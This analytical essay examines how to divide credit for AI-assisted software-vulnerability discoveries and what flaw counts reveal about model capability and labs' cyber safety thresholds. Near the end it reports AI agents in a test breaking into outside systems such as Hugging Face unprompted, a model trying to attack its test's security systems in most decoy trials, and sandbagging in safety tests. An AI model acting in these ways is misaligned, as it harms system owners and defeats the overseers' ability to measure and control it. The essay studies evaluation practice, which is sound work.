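Some of the largest increases may hardly appear in either count. Garrity (2026) reported in an earlier article, *The First CVE Wave*, that Chrome's CVE disclosures had risen 563% from the year before. He suspected that Google was using Mythos Preview and its own models, but found no confirmation of which tools were responsible.

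Published records also lag far behind the searches. When Garrity wrote his half-year report, he could trace only 126 CVE records to the 23,019 candidates in Anthropic's May announcement.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws that let outsiders run their own code on a server. Willison quotes a timeline from Wiz, the security company that found the first flaw. According to the timeline, Wiz Research discovered it on August 19 "using Wiz Atlas, Gemini 4 Argon, and GPT-5.6 Sol". Atlas is Wiz's own tool, and the two models come from Google and OpenAI.

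This is a generous credit line by current standards, since it names the team, the tool and both models. But several different stories would fit it:

- Atlas ran both models, and each found the flaw independently.
- One model found the flaw, and the other checked it.
- A researcher suspected a part of PHP and asked the models to examine it.
- The models produced a long list of candidates, and a researcher picked out the real one.

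The first story would be strong evidence about both models, while the second would be evidence of discovery by only one. In the third, the researcher did much of the narrowing by giving a hint. In the fourth, the researcher shares credit for the sorting, and how much depends on the length of the list.

The next two timeline entries record that the attack worked against Drupal and WordPress, two programs for running websites, but not who or what confirmed it. A CVE record could list Wiz as the finder and the other three as tools, but that would add almost nothing unless someone also wrote down what each of them did.

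News coverage credited the finders in even less detail. The headline of Booth's (2026) *Time* article, *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, names neither Wiz nor a model. Calif also had a claim to credit, since it had reported the flaws too, and Lbath and colleagues write that three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks.

Naming the exact model still leaves out the harness and the human help used with it. At the CVE Program's (2026) July forum on AI-enabled discovery, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that results depend heavily on the harness, the context and the workflow, not just on the model. Lbath and colleagues recommend that records name the tool that found a flaw. This would make the counts more complete, but it would not distinguish between the four stories about PHP.

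### Would anyone have found it without X?

Some finders divide the credit themselves. Naveen Sunkavally found CVE-2026-34197, a flaw in the messaging software ActiveMQ, with Claude's help. Garrity quotes him as calling the result "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". Sunkavally gave Claude a couple of basic prompts, set up a copy of ActiveMQ where it could test its findings, and decided that this flaw was worth reporting, which he says is not true of many of Claude's findings.

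His percentages may fairly summarize who did the work, but the test for causation is whether anyone would have found the flaw without a given contribution. Suppose Sunkavally would have missed the flaw without Claude, and Claude could not have confirmed it without the test copy. Each contribution was then necessary, so Claude and Sunkavally both deserve 100% of the causal credit.

Credit can total 200% without contradiction when a discovery required both the AI system and the human operator. Asking which contributed more would be as odd as asking which of two keys did more to open a safe that needs both.

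The same test can also give nobody credit. If Wiz or either of the other two parties had never looked at PHP, the remaining two would still have reported the flaw before the October release. By this reasoning, none of the three made a difference to whether PHP's developers knew about it in time.

A test of what would have happened without a contributor must specify a date. Wiz reported the flaw on August 24, and if the others had not yet done so, PHP's developers would not have known about it that day without Wiz. The test must also specify who or what would have replaced the missing contributor. Without Carlini, another Anthropic engineer might have run the same harness on FreeBSD. Without Mythos Preview, Carlini could have used Opus 4.6, which might or might not have found the flaw. Someone who assumes no replacement will give a contributor more credit than someone who assumes a competent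 one.

### Dividing the credit into shares

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result in 1953. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, and record how much each one adds to the result on joining. What someone adds depends on who is already there, so the calculation averages over every possible order. A contributor's Shapley value is that average:

Share of i = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

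Here n is the number of contributors, n! is the number of possible orders, S is the set of contributors who joined before i, and v(S) is the success rate that S achieves on its own.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the full result; contributors who add the same amount in every situation get equal shares; someone who never adds anything gets nothing; and a contributor's share in two separate projects combined equals the sum of their shares in each.

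Suppose a model, a harness and a hint all contribute to the search for a flaw. These invented figures give the chance of finding it with each combination, first with one model and then with a stronger one.

| What the search has | First model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Model and harness | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Model and hint | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.95 |
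| Anything without the model | 0 | 0 |

With the first model, the loss from removing a single contributor is 0.9 for the model, 0.3 for the harness and 0.4 for the hint. These losses add up to 1.6, but there is only 0.9 to divide. The Shapley calculation avoids this by averaging what each contributor adds over all six orders in which the three can be combined.

| Order of joining | Model adds | Harness adds | Hint adds |
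|---|---|---|---|
| Model, harness, hint | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Model, hint, harness | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Harness, model, hint | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Hint, model, harness | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Harness, hint, model | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Hint, harness, model | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The model gets 0.50 of the 0.90, or about 56%, while the hint gets 25% and the harness 19%. The harness and the hint partly overlap, so each adds less when the other is already present. The harness adds 0.45 without the hint but only 0.30 with it.

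With the stronger model, the shares become about 0.883 for the model and 0.033 each for the harness and the hint. The harness and the effort its builder put into it are unchanged, but its share has fallen by about four fifths because the new model can usually find the flaw alone.

A share of credit therefore applies only to a particular combination of contributors at a particular date. It would be a mistake to apply a harness's share measured with a 2025 model to a discovery made with a 2026 model. The invented figures exaggerate the effect, but in the coding tests, too, the choice of harness mattered much less for stronger models.

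### What the shares depend on

The calculation needs a success rate for each combination of contributors, and researchers rarely measure these rates. Three contributors have eight possible combinations, and seven have 128. The tests on the FreeBSD flaw can't supply the rates, because the testers used different models and scoring rules.

Each rate also takes many runs to measure. In the invented example, the hint deserves more credit than the harness because the hint raises the first model's success rate to 60%, while the harness raises it to only 50%. If someone ran each combination only ten times, the harness would appear to deserve more credit about one time in four.

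Heelan's experiments with o3 allow a rough division of credit for a real flaw. The model found the known Linux flaw in 8% of runs on his smaller selection of code and 1% on the larger one. The older Sonnet 3.5 never found it in the smaller selection, and presumably would not have found it in the larger one either. On that assumption, 4.5 of the eight percentage points are credited to using o3 instead of Sonnet 3.5, and 3.5 to Heelan's smaller selection.

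If we compare o3 with Sonnet 3.7, the order reverses. Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3% of runs on the smaller selection. If we assume that it too would have found nothing in the larger one, o3 gets three points and Heelan's selection gets five. Heelan's share changes only because we imagine him using a different model in o3's absence. All these figures are shaky because the 1% comes from a single successful run.

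The answer also depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose we add the person who types the command that starts the search in the invented example. Nothing happens without this person or the model, so each gets about 0.32. The harness falls to 0.11 and the hint to 0.15, so the person who types one command gets more credit than the harness and the hint combined.

This absurd result comes from comparing the outcome with what would have happened if no one had been at the keyboard. A realistic comparison would assume that a substitute was there. Anyone could have typed the command, so the person who did would get almost no credit. An expert who gave a rare hint would get much more, because a substitute could not easily have supplied it.

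Grouping also affects the shares, though often less. If one operator built the harness and supplied the hint, we could treat these as one contribution. Doing so raises the operator's share from 0.40, the sum of the two separate shares, to 0.425, and lowers the model's share to 0.475. A company could choose the grouping that makes its own part look larger.

The model is the work of people, including the engineers who trained it and the programmers whose code it learned from. If we replace the model with these two groups and count each as an indispensable contributor, together they get 0.64 instead of the model's 0.50. The calculation is the same as for the person who types the command.

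Whether to trace the model's share of the credit back to the earlier work it learned from depends on why we are dividing the credit. To judge what the model can do for other operators, we should treat it as one contributor, since all that earlier work comes with it. But someone who wants to know whose skill led to the discovery has a reason to consider the earlier work separately. If Mythos Preview recognized the FreeBSD flaw because its training data included MIT's 2007 fix, the programmer who wrote that fix deserves some of the credit.

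### Degrees of responsibility

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility that doesn't have to add up to a fixed total across contributors. A contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the contribution became decisive. Something that was not a cause has a degree of zero.

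Voting is their standard example. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six voters is decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

Applied to vulnerability discovery, the measure still gives partial credit to contributors when others would have found the flaw without them.

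| What the discovery needed | Contributor | Decisive alone? | Shapley share | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fuzzer, a driver and an index of the code | Each of the three | Yes | 1/3 | 1 |
| A model, plus either a harness or a hint | Model | Yes | 2/3 | 1 |
| | Harness or hint, each | No | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Any one of three teams | Each team | No | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first case is a simplified version of the 2024 OpenSSL discovery. The last resembles the PHP flaw, if the question is whether its developers would have known about it by October. In the second case, all three contributors were present, so removing the harness alone would have changed nothing. The harness becomes decisive after one other change, removing the hint, so its degree is 1/2.

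Adding a person who types the starting command reduces everyone else's Shapley share but not their degree of responsibility. That person still gets a degree of 1, though, so the degree of responsibility is no better than the Shapley value at separating a trivial but necessary contribution from a difficult one. It also counts every change equally, whether it removes a one-word hint or a harness that took two years to build.

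The basic measure also cannot represent success rates. It needs a yes-or-no account of what the discovery depended on, so a harness that raises the chance of success from 60% to 90% must count as either necessary or unnecessary. Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty with a related measure, the degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that someone considers possible. Using it here would require estimating how likely each situation was, and researchers have seldom measured these likelihoods either.

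The choice between the two measures depends partly on the type of reward. A bug bounty is a fixed sum, so the shares must add up to the total, as Shapley values do. A CVE record has no maximum number of credits, so naming the person who built the harness doesn't reduce the credit given to the model or the person who ran it.

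## What the counts show about unassisted capability

Dividing the credit for a discovery looks back at work already done. People who decide whether to release or restrict a model need to know what it could do next, perhaps in very different hands, and they often treat the number of flaws found with it as evidence. The argument from such a count usually runs like this:

1. A system that included the model found N confirmed flaws.
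2. The people involved added little.
3. Whatever they did add would be available in the situation of concern, such as an attack by a beginner.
4. So the model could do the same in that situation.

The argument needs only one of its two premises about people to be true, either that they added almost nothing or that everyone can get the help they gave. For example, Anthropic's searches owe a lot to the engineers who built Claude Code, but Anthropic's customers can use Claude Code too. The argument fails when people supplied something that mattered to the result and would be missing from the situation of concern.

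| Premise | Good evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system found N real flaws | Outside verdicts on every candidate, or on a random sample | A total that only the operator has checked |
| People added little | Repeated runs with and without their help | A statement that nobody intervened during the run |
| Their help would be available | A named type of attacker, with that attacker's skills, budget and access to the model | A successful search inside the company that built the model |

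### What a total leaves out

Even when every finding is confirmed, the total is weak evidence of how reliably a model finds flaws. The number of flaws it missed is unknown, so 500 findings could be nearly all the flaws in the code or a small fraction of them.

The number of flaws found also depends on the budget. If a model has a 2% chance of finding a new flaw in each run, 50,000 runs will find about 1,000 flaws and 500 runs about ten. The model is equally capable in both cases, but someone who can afford only 500 runs could not find as many flaws as a company that paid for 50,000.

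### Whether people added little

"Little human help" can mean that people spent little time or that their work made little difference. A log of the session, like the 44 prompts that Calif published, records what people did. Measuring how much their work mattered requires repeating the search without it, which operators rarely do.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports "expert-led assessments" in which the model Astra discovered unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. The experts could have led these assessments by choosing the target and grading the result, or by steering the model whenever it got stuck, but OpenAI doesn't say which they did.

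Another OpenAI test produced clearer evidence by accident. The company gave Astra 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and asked it to build exploits. All 20 had become public between June and August 2026, so the model was less likely to have seen them in training. While working on them, Astra discovered two more flaws that the maintainers didn't know about and used them in an exploit. People had chosen V8 and prepared the test, but they couldn't have given the model hints about these two flaws because nobody knew they existed.

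### Whether the same help would be available

Judging this premise requires specifying the situation of concern. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, recommends writing detailed threat scenarios that describe the attacker, the techniques, the likely damage and the bottlenecks in an attack where AI would help most.

Some kinds of help are much easier to get than others. Anyone can download a published harness, and anyone with enough money can pay for more runs. An attacker would find it harder to match the resources Palo Alto Networks had when it searched its own products, including staff who knew how the software worked.

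Less restricted access to a model is another form of help. OpenAI's published results for Astra reflect the version available to approved security specialists, not the ordinary one. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A count produced with the less restricted version could therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do.

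A conclusion about what beginners can do is valid only for a particular date, because a company may publish its harness or widen access to its model at any time.

### One count, four questions

A count of discovered vulnerabilities can be evidence about what a model does without an operator, what a novice does with a model, what an expert does with a model, or how much is gained over earlier tools. Each of these uses requires subtracting different contributions from the count.

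| Question | Subtract | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| What could the model do with no operator? | People's choice of targets, hints, interventions and sorting | Tools and network access the model would have anyway |
| What could a novice do with it? | Expert hints and judgment, and any private harness | Public harnesses, obvious targets, manual labor and persistence |
| What could an expert do with it? | Only help an outside expert couldn't get, such as the vendor's inside knowledge | Expert choices, hints, harness-building and sorting |
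| How much does it add to earlier tools? | Whatever the same people would have found with those tools | The same people, time and budget on both sides |

The answers can be far apart. Suppose a company reports 1,000 confirmed flaws and has recorded how much help the model had with each.

| Help the model had | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| The name of the program, in a free public harness | 300 |
| The name of the program, in the company's private harness | 400 |
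| An expert's hint about where to look or what to look for | 200 |
| An expert's intervention during the run | 100 |

All 1,000 flaws count as evidence about what an expert with similar tools could find. For a novice, the figure is 300, or 700 if the company publishes its harness, provided that software rather than an expert confirmed the findings. If the same people could have found 250 of the flaws with older tools, the gain is 750. None of the 1,000 is direct evidence about a model with no operator, because a person specified every program to examine.

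The figure for a novice is conservative because the model might eventually have found some of the 300 flaws in the last two rows without the expert. The records can't show how many.

It is easy to exaggerate how much AI systems improve on earlier tools when nobody runs those tools for comparison. The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 planted flaws, of which an ordinary fuzzer missed only 22.

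Using the previous model as the baseline can also make a large cumulative gain look modest. If each new model finds 50% more flaws than the one before, the fifth new model finds about 7.6 times as many as the original, but each comparison shows only a 50% improvement.

If a model has no operator, another question is whether it will attempt an attack at all. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a test called ExploitGym broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testers had given the agents tools and told them to develop exploits, but had not told them to attack those systems. This incident is much better evidence about how a model acts without an operator than a long list of flaws in programs that people selected.

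OpenAI later placed decoys around similar tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra is better at finding and exploiting flaws, so ranking the models by the number of flaws they found would have wrongly placed Astra above Sol for this risk.

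### What the companies' safety frameworks ask

AI companies publish frameworks specifying which abilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind and Anthropic treat cyber abilities differently.

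| Framework | Cyber threshold | Closest question |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or through "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Gain over earlier tools |
| OpenAI, Critical | With tools, the model can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" and no human intervenes; or it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from "only a high level desired goal" | A model with no operator, once someone has set the goal |
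| Google DeepMind | Cyber capability levels, which the framework places under misuse | A person with a model |
| Anthropic | None | None |

OpenAI's High threshold doesn't specify how skilled the operator is. Its threshold for biological and chemical weapons does, because it covers meaningful help to novices, whom OpenAI defines as people with "a basic relevant technical background". OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021. For every danger it tracks, including cyberattacks, it similarly asks whether the harm would have been possible with existing tools, and again gives 2021 as an example. That baseline avoids the problem of small steps between models, but it gives the newest model credit for everything AI has added since 2021.

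*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the High threshold requires "automating", even though AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. The objection is reasonable, because an expert who finds ten times as many flaws with a model's help is dangerous even while still directing every search. The broader phrase about removing bottlenecks might cover this case, but both of OpenAI's examples involve automation.

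The same critique calls the Critical threshold extremely high. Astra reached it less than 17 months after OpenAI published the framework. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It concluded on September 1 that Astra had, and released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the threshold.

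OpenAI's explanation for general readers is less strict than the threshold itself. In it, OpenAI says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step", whereas the threshold rules out human intervention. A search in which an expert guided three steps out of 20 would fit the explanation but not the threshold. OpenAI also says that the model needs "the right tools and access", which people would have to provide. A novice could benefit from a model at this level only after obtaining both.

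According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. It still used the existing thresholds when it rated Astra in September.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* groups cyber capabilities with chemical and biological weapons and harmful manipulation, and covers misaligned models separately. Its cyber levels therefore concern people misusing a model rather than a model acting alone. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its Critical Capability Levels for the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes that addition but criticizes the framework for relying on the company's internal judgment.

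Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic (2026) still listed the version that took effect in July as current on December 2. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's risk report, notes that the report also had no chapter or rating for cyberattacks, even though they changed its contents more than anything else did.

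Anthropic already uses three of the four questions for other dangers. For known weapons, it asks what people with "basic technical backgrounds" could do with a model's help. For new weapons, it asks whether a model could replace one of the world's few leading specialists on a well-funded team, using the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. For sabotage, it considers what an AI system might do on its own. A cyber threshold could take any of these forms, but each would need evidence other than the flaw counts Anthropic publishes.

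### The argument from elicitation

Safety testers have good reason to object to subtracting experts' help when measuring what a model can do. Elicitation, or drawing out a model's best performance, takes expertise. On this view, an expert who builds a good harness reveals an ability the model already has. Skilled attackers would do the same work, so a company that discounted its experts' help would underestimate the danger.

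OpenAI's framework adopts this reasoning. Its tests are meant to approximate everything that the attacker in a threat scenario could get out of a model, so testers use the most powerful settings, the best available harnesses, and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. If OpenAI planned to let anyone download the model, testers might also retrain it, because attackers could. Since harnesses keep improving, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what people may later achieve.

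This is the right approach for estimating what an expert attacker could do, because an attacker who knows how to build a harness will use one. It also helps predict what novices may be able to do later, since harnesses that are private now may become free to download.

But it supports claims only about assisted capability. The relation between the quantities is roughly:

Success with no help ≤ success with the help given ≤ success with the best possible help

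A test measures what a model can do with the help it is given. The result is a lower bound on what the model could do with the best possible help, and usually an upper bound on what it could do with none. OpenAI can therefore call its result a lower bound without implying that the model would do as well for a beginner. The upper bound can fail when the help is bad, as when Kettle's extra inspiration misled the models.

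Some help also does more than reveal an ability because it contains part of the answer, as Fort's wraparound hint for the OpenBSD flaw did. Advice to keep looking, or a tool for running the program, contains no information about a particular flaw.

One way to check whether human help gave away the answer is to fix all the help before anyone knows what the flaws are, then try it on new targets. The AI Cyber Challenge did this by locking the teams out of their systems before the final. Provos's workflow also passed a version of this test when it found unknown flaws with prompts he had written after his work on OpenBSD. Help that passes cannot contain the answer to the new problem, but it is still help that a novice would have to get from somewhere.

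### When a count is too low

Poor elicitation can make a model look much weaker than it is. In an October 2024 note on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its safety tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which keeps the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, but it began tracking such gaps and lengthened the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush this work.

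Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase a model's chance of finding a flaw. A model that finds a flaw in 2% of runs will usually fail a test that allows one attempt, but with 100 independent attempts it has an 87% chance of finding the flaw at least once. An attacker with a crash detector could identify a successful attempt without reading all 100.

A model may also refuse a task it could perform, so OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses. Or it may sandbag, which means performing differently in a safety test than in real use. If OpenAI can't find a way around this, its framework recommends relying on a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

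A low count from one weak set-up is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. Anyone who had seen only Semgrep's test of the FreeBSD flaw, for example, could have badly underestimated what Claude Opus 4.6 would do in Vidoc's harness.

### What a report should state

Most of these problems come from missing information that the operator already has. A report of AI-found flaws should state:

- who chose the targets, and why
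- the exact prompts, including any hints
- what the harness does, who built it, and what they changed after earlier searches
- every time a person intervened during a run
- the number of runs, including those that found nothing
- how many candidates people rejected, and for what reasons
- how many hours people spent on each stage, and what skills they had

Anthropic's announcement of April 2026, in which it reported thousands of serious flaws found almost always without human intervention, covers part of this list.

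| Item | What Anthropic disclosed in April | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Several programs by name, and its reasons for concentrating on memory errors | A complete list |
| Prompts | The gist of a one-paragraph request | The exact text |
| Harness | The main steps, and its use in earlier searches | How staff had developed it and adapted it to each target |
| Interventions | None after the initial request for the FreeBSD flaw, and almost none overall | The number of exceptions, and what people did in them |
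| Runs | About 1,000 on OpenBSD, and about 7,000 in a comparison of models | The total |
| Rejected candidates | How often contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings, for 198 reports | How many candidates people had rejected |
| Hours and skill | The team's long experience with memory errors, and its use of contractors | The hours anyone spent |

The April count was far higher than the number of flaws people had checked. Later outside reviews support the claim to have found thousands of real flaws, but they often don't support the severity ratings the model gave them.

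The evidence that people added little is much stronger for the runs themselves than for the work before and after them. Carlini's later emails described his preparation for the FreeBSD search, but nobody outside the company has a similar account for the other flaws.

Few attackers could have repeated the search in April, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners. That protection lasted less than five months, until OpenAI released Astra with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

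The April evidence is therefore strongest on what experts could do with Mythos Preview and a good harness. The comparisons with Opus 4.6 show a large gain over an earlier model, especially in building exploits. The evidence about novices is the brief account of Anthropic's engineers without security training. The count offers almost no evidence of what a model could do without an operator, because people chose the programs.

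Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the names of programs with unfixed flaws. That reason doesn't apply to the total number of runs, the number of exceptions to "almost always", the number of rejected candidates or the hours of human work. Readers could have learned much more about the model from those totals, which would not have helped an attacker find a flaw.
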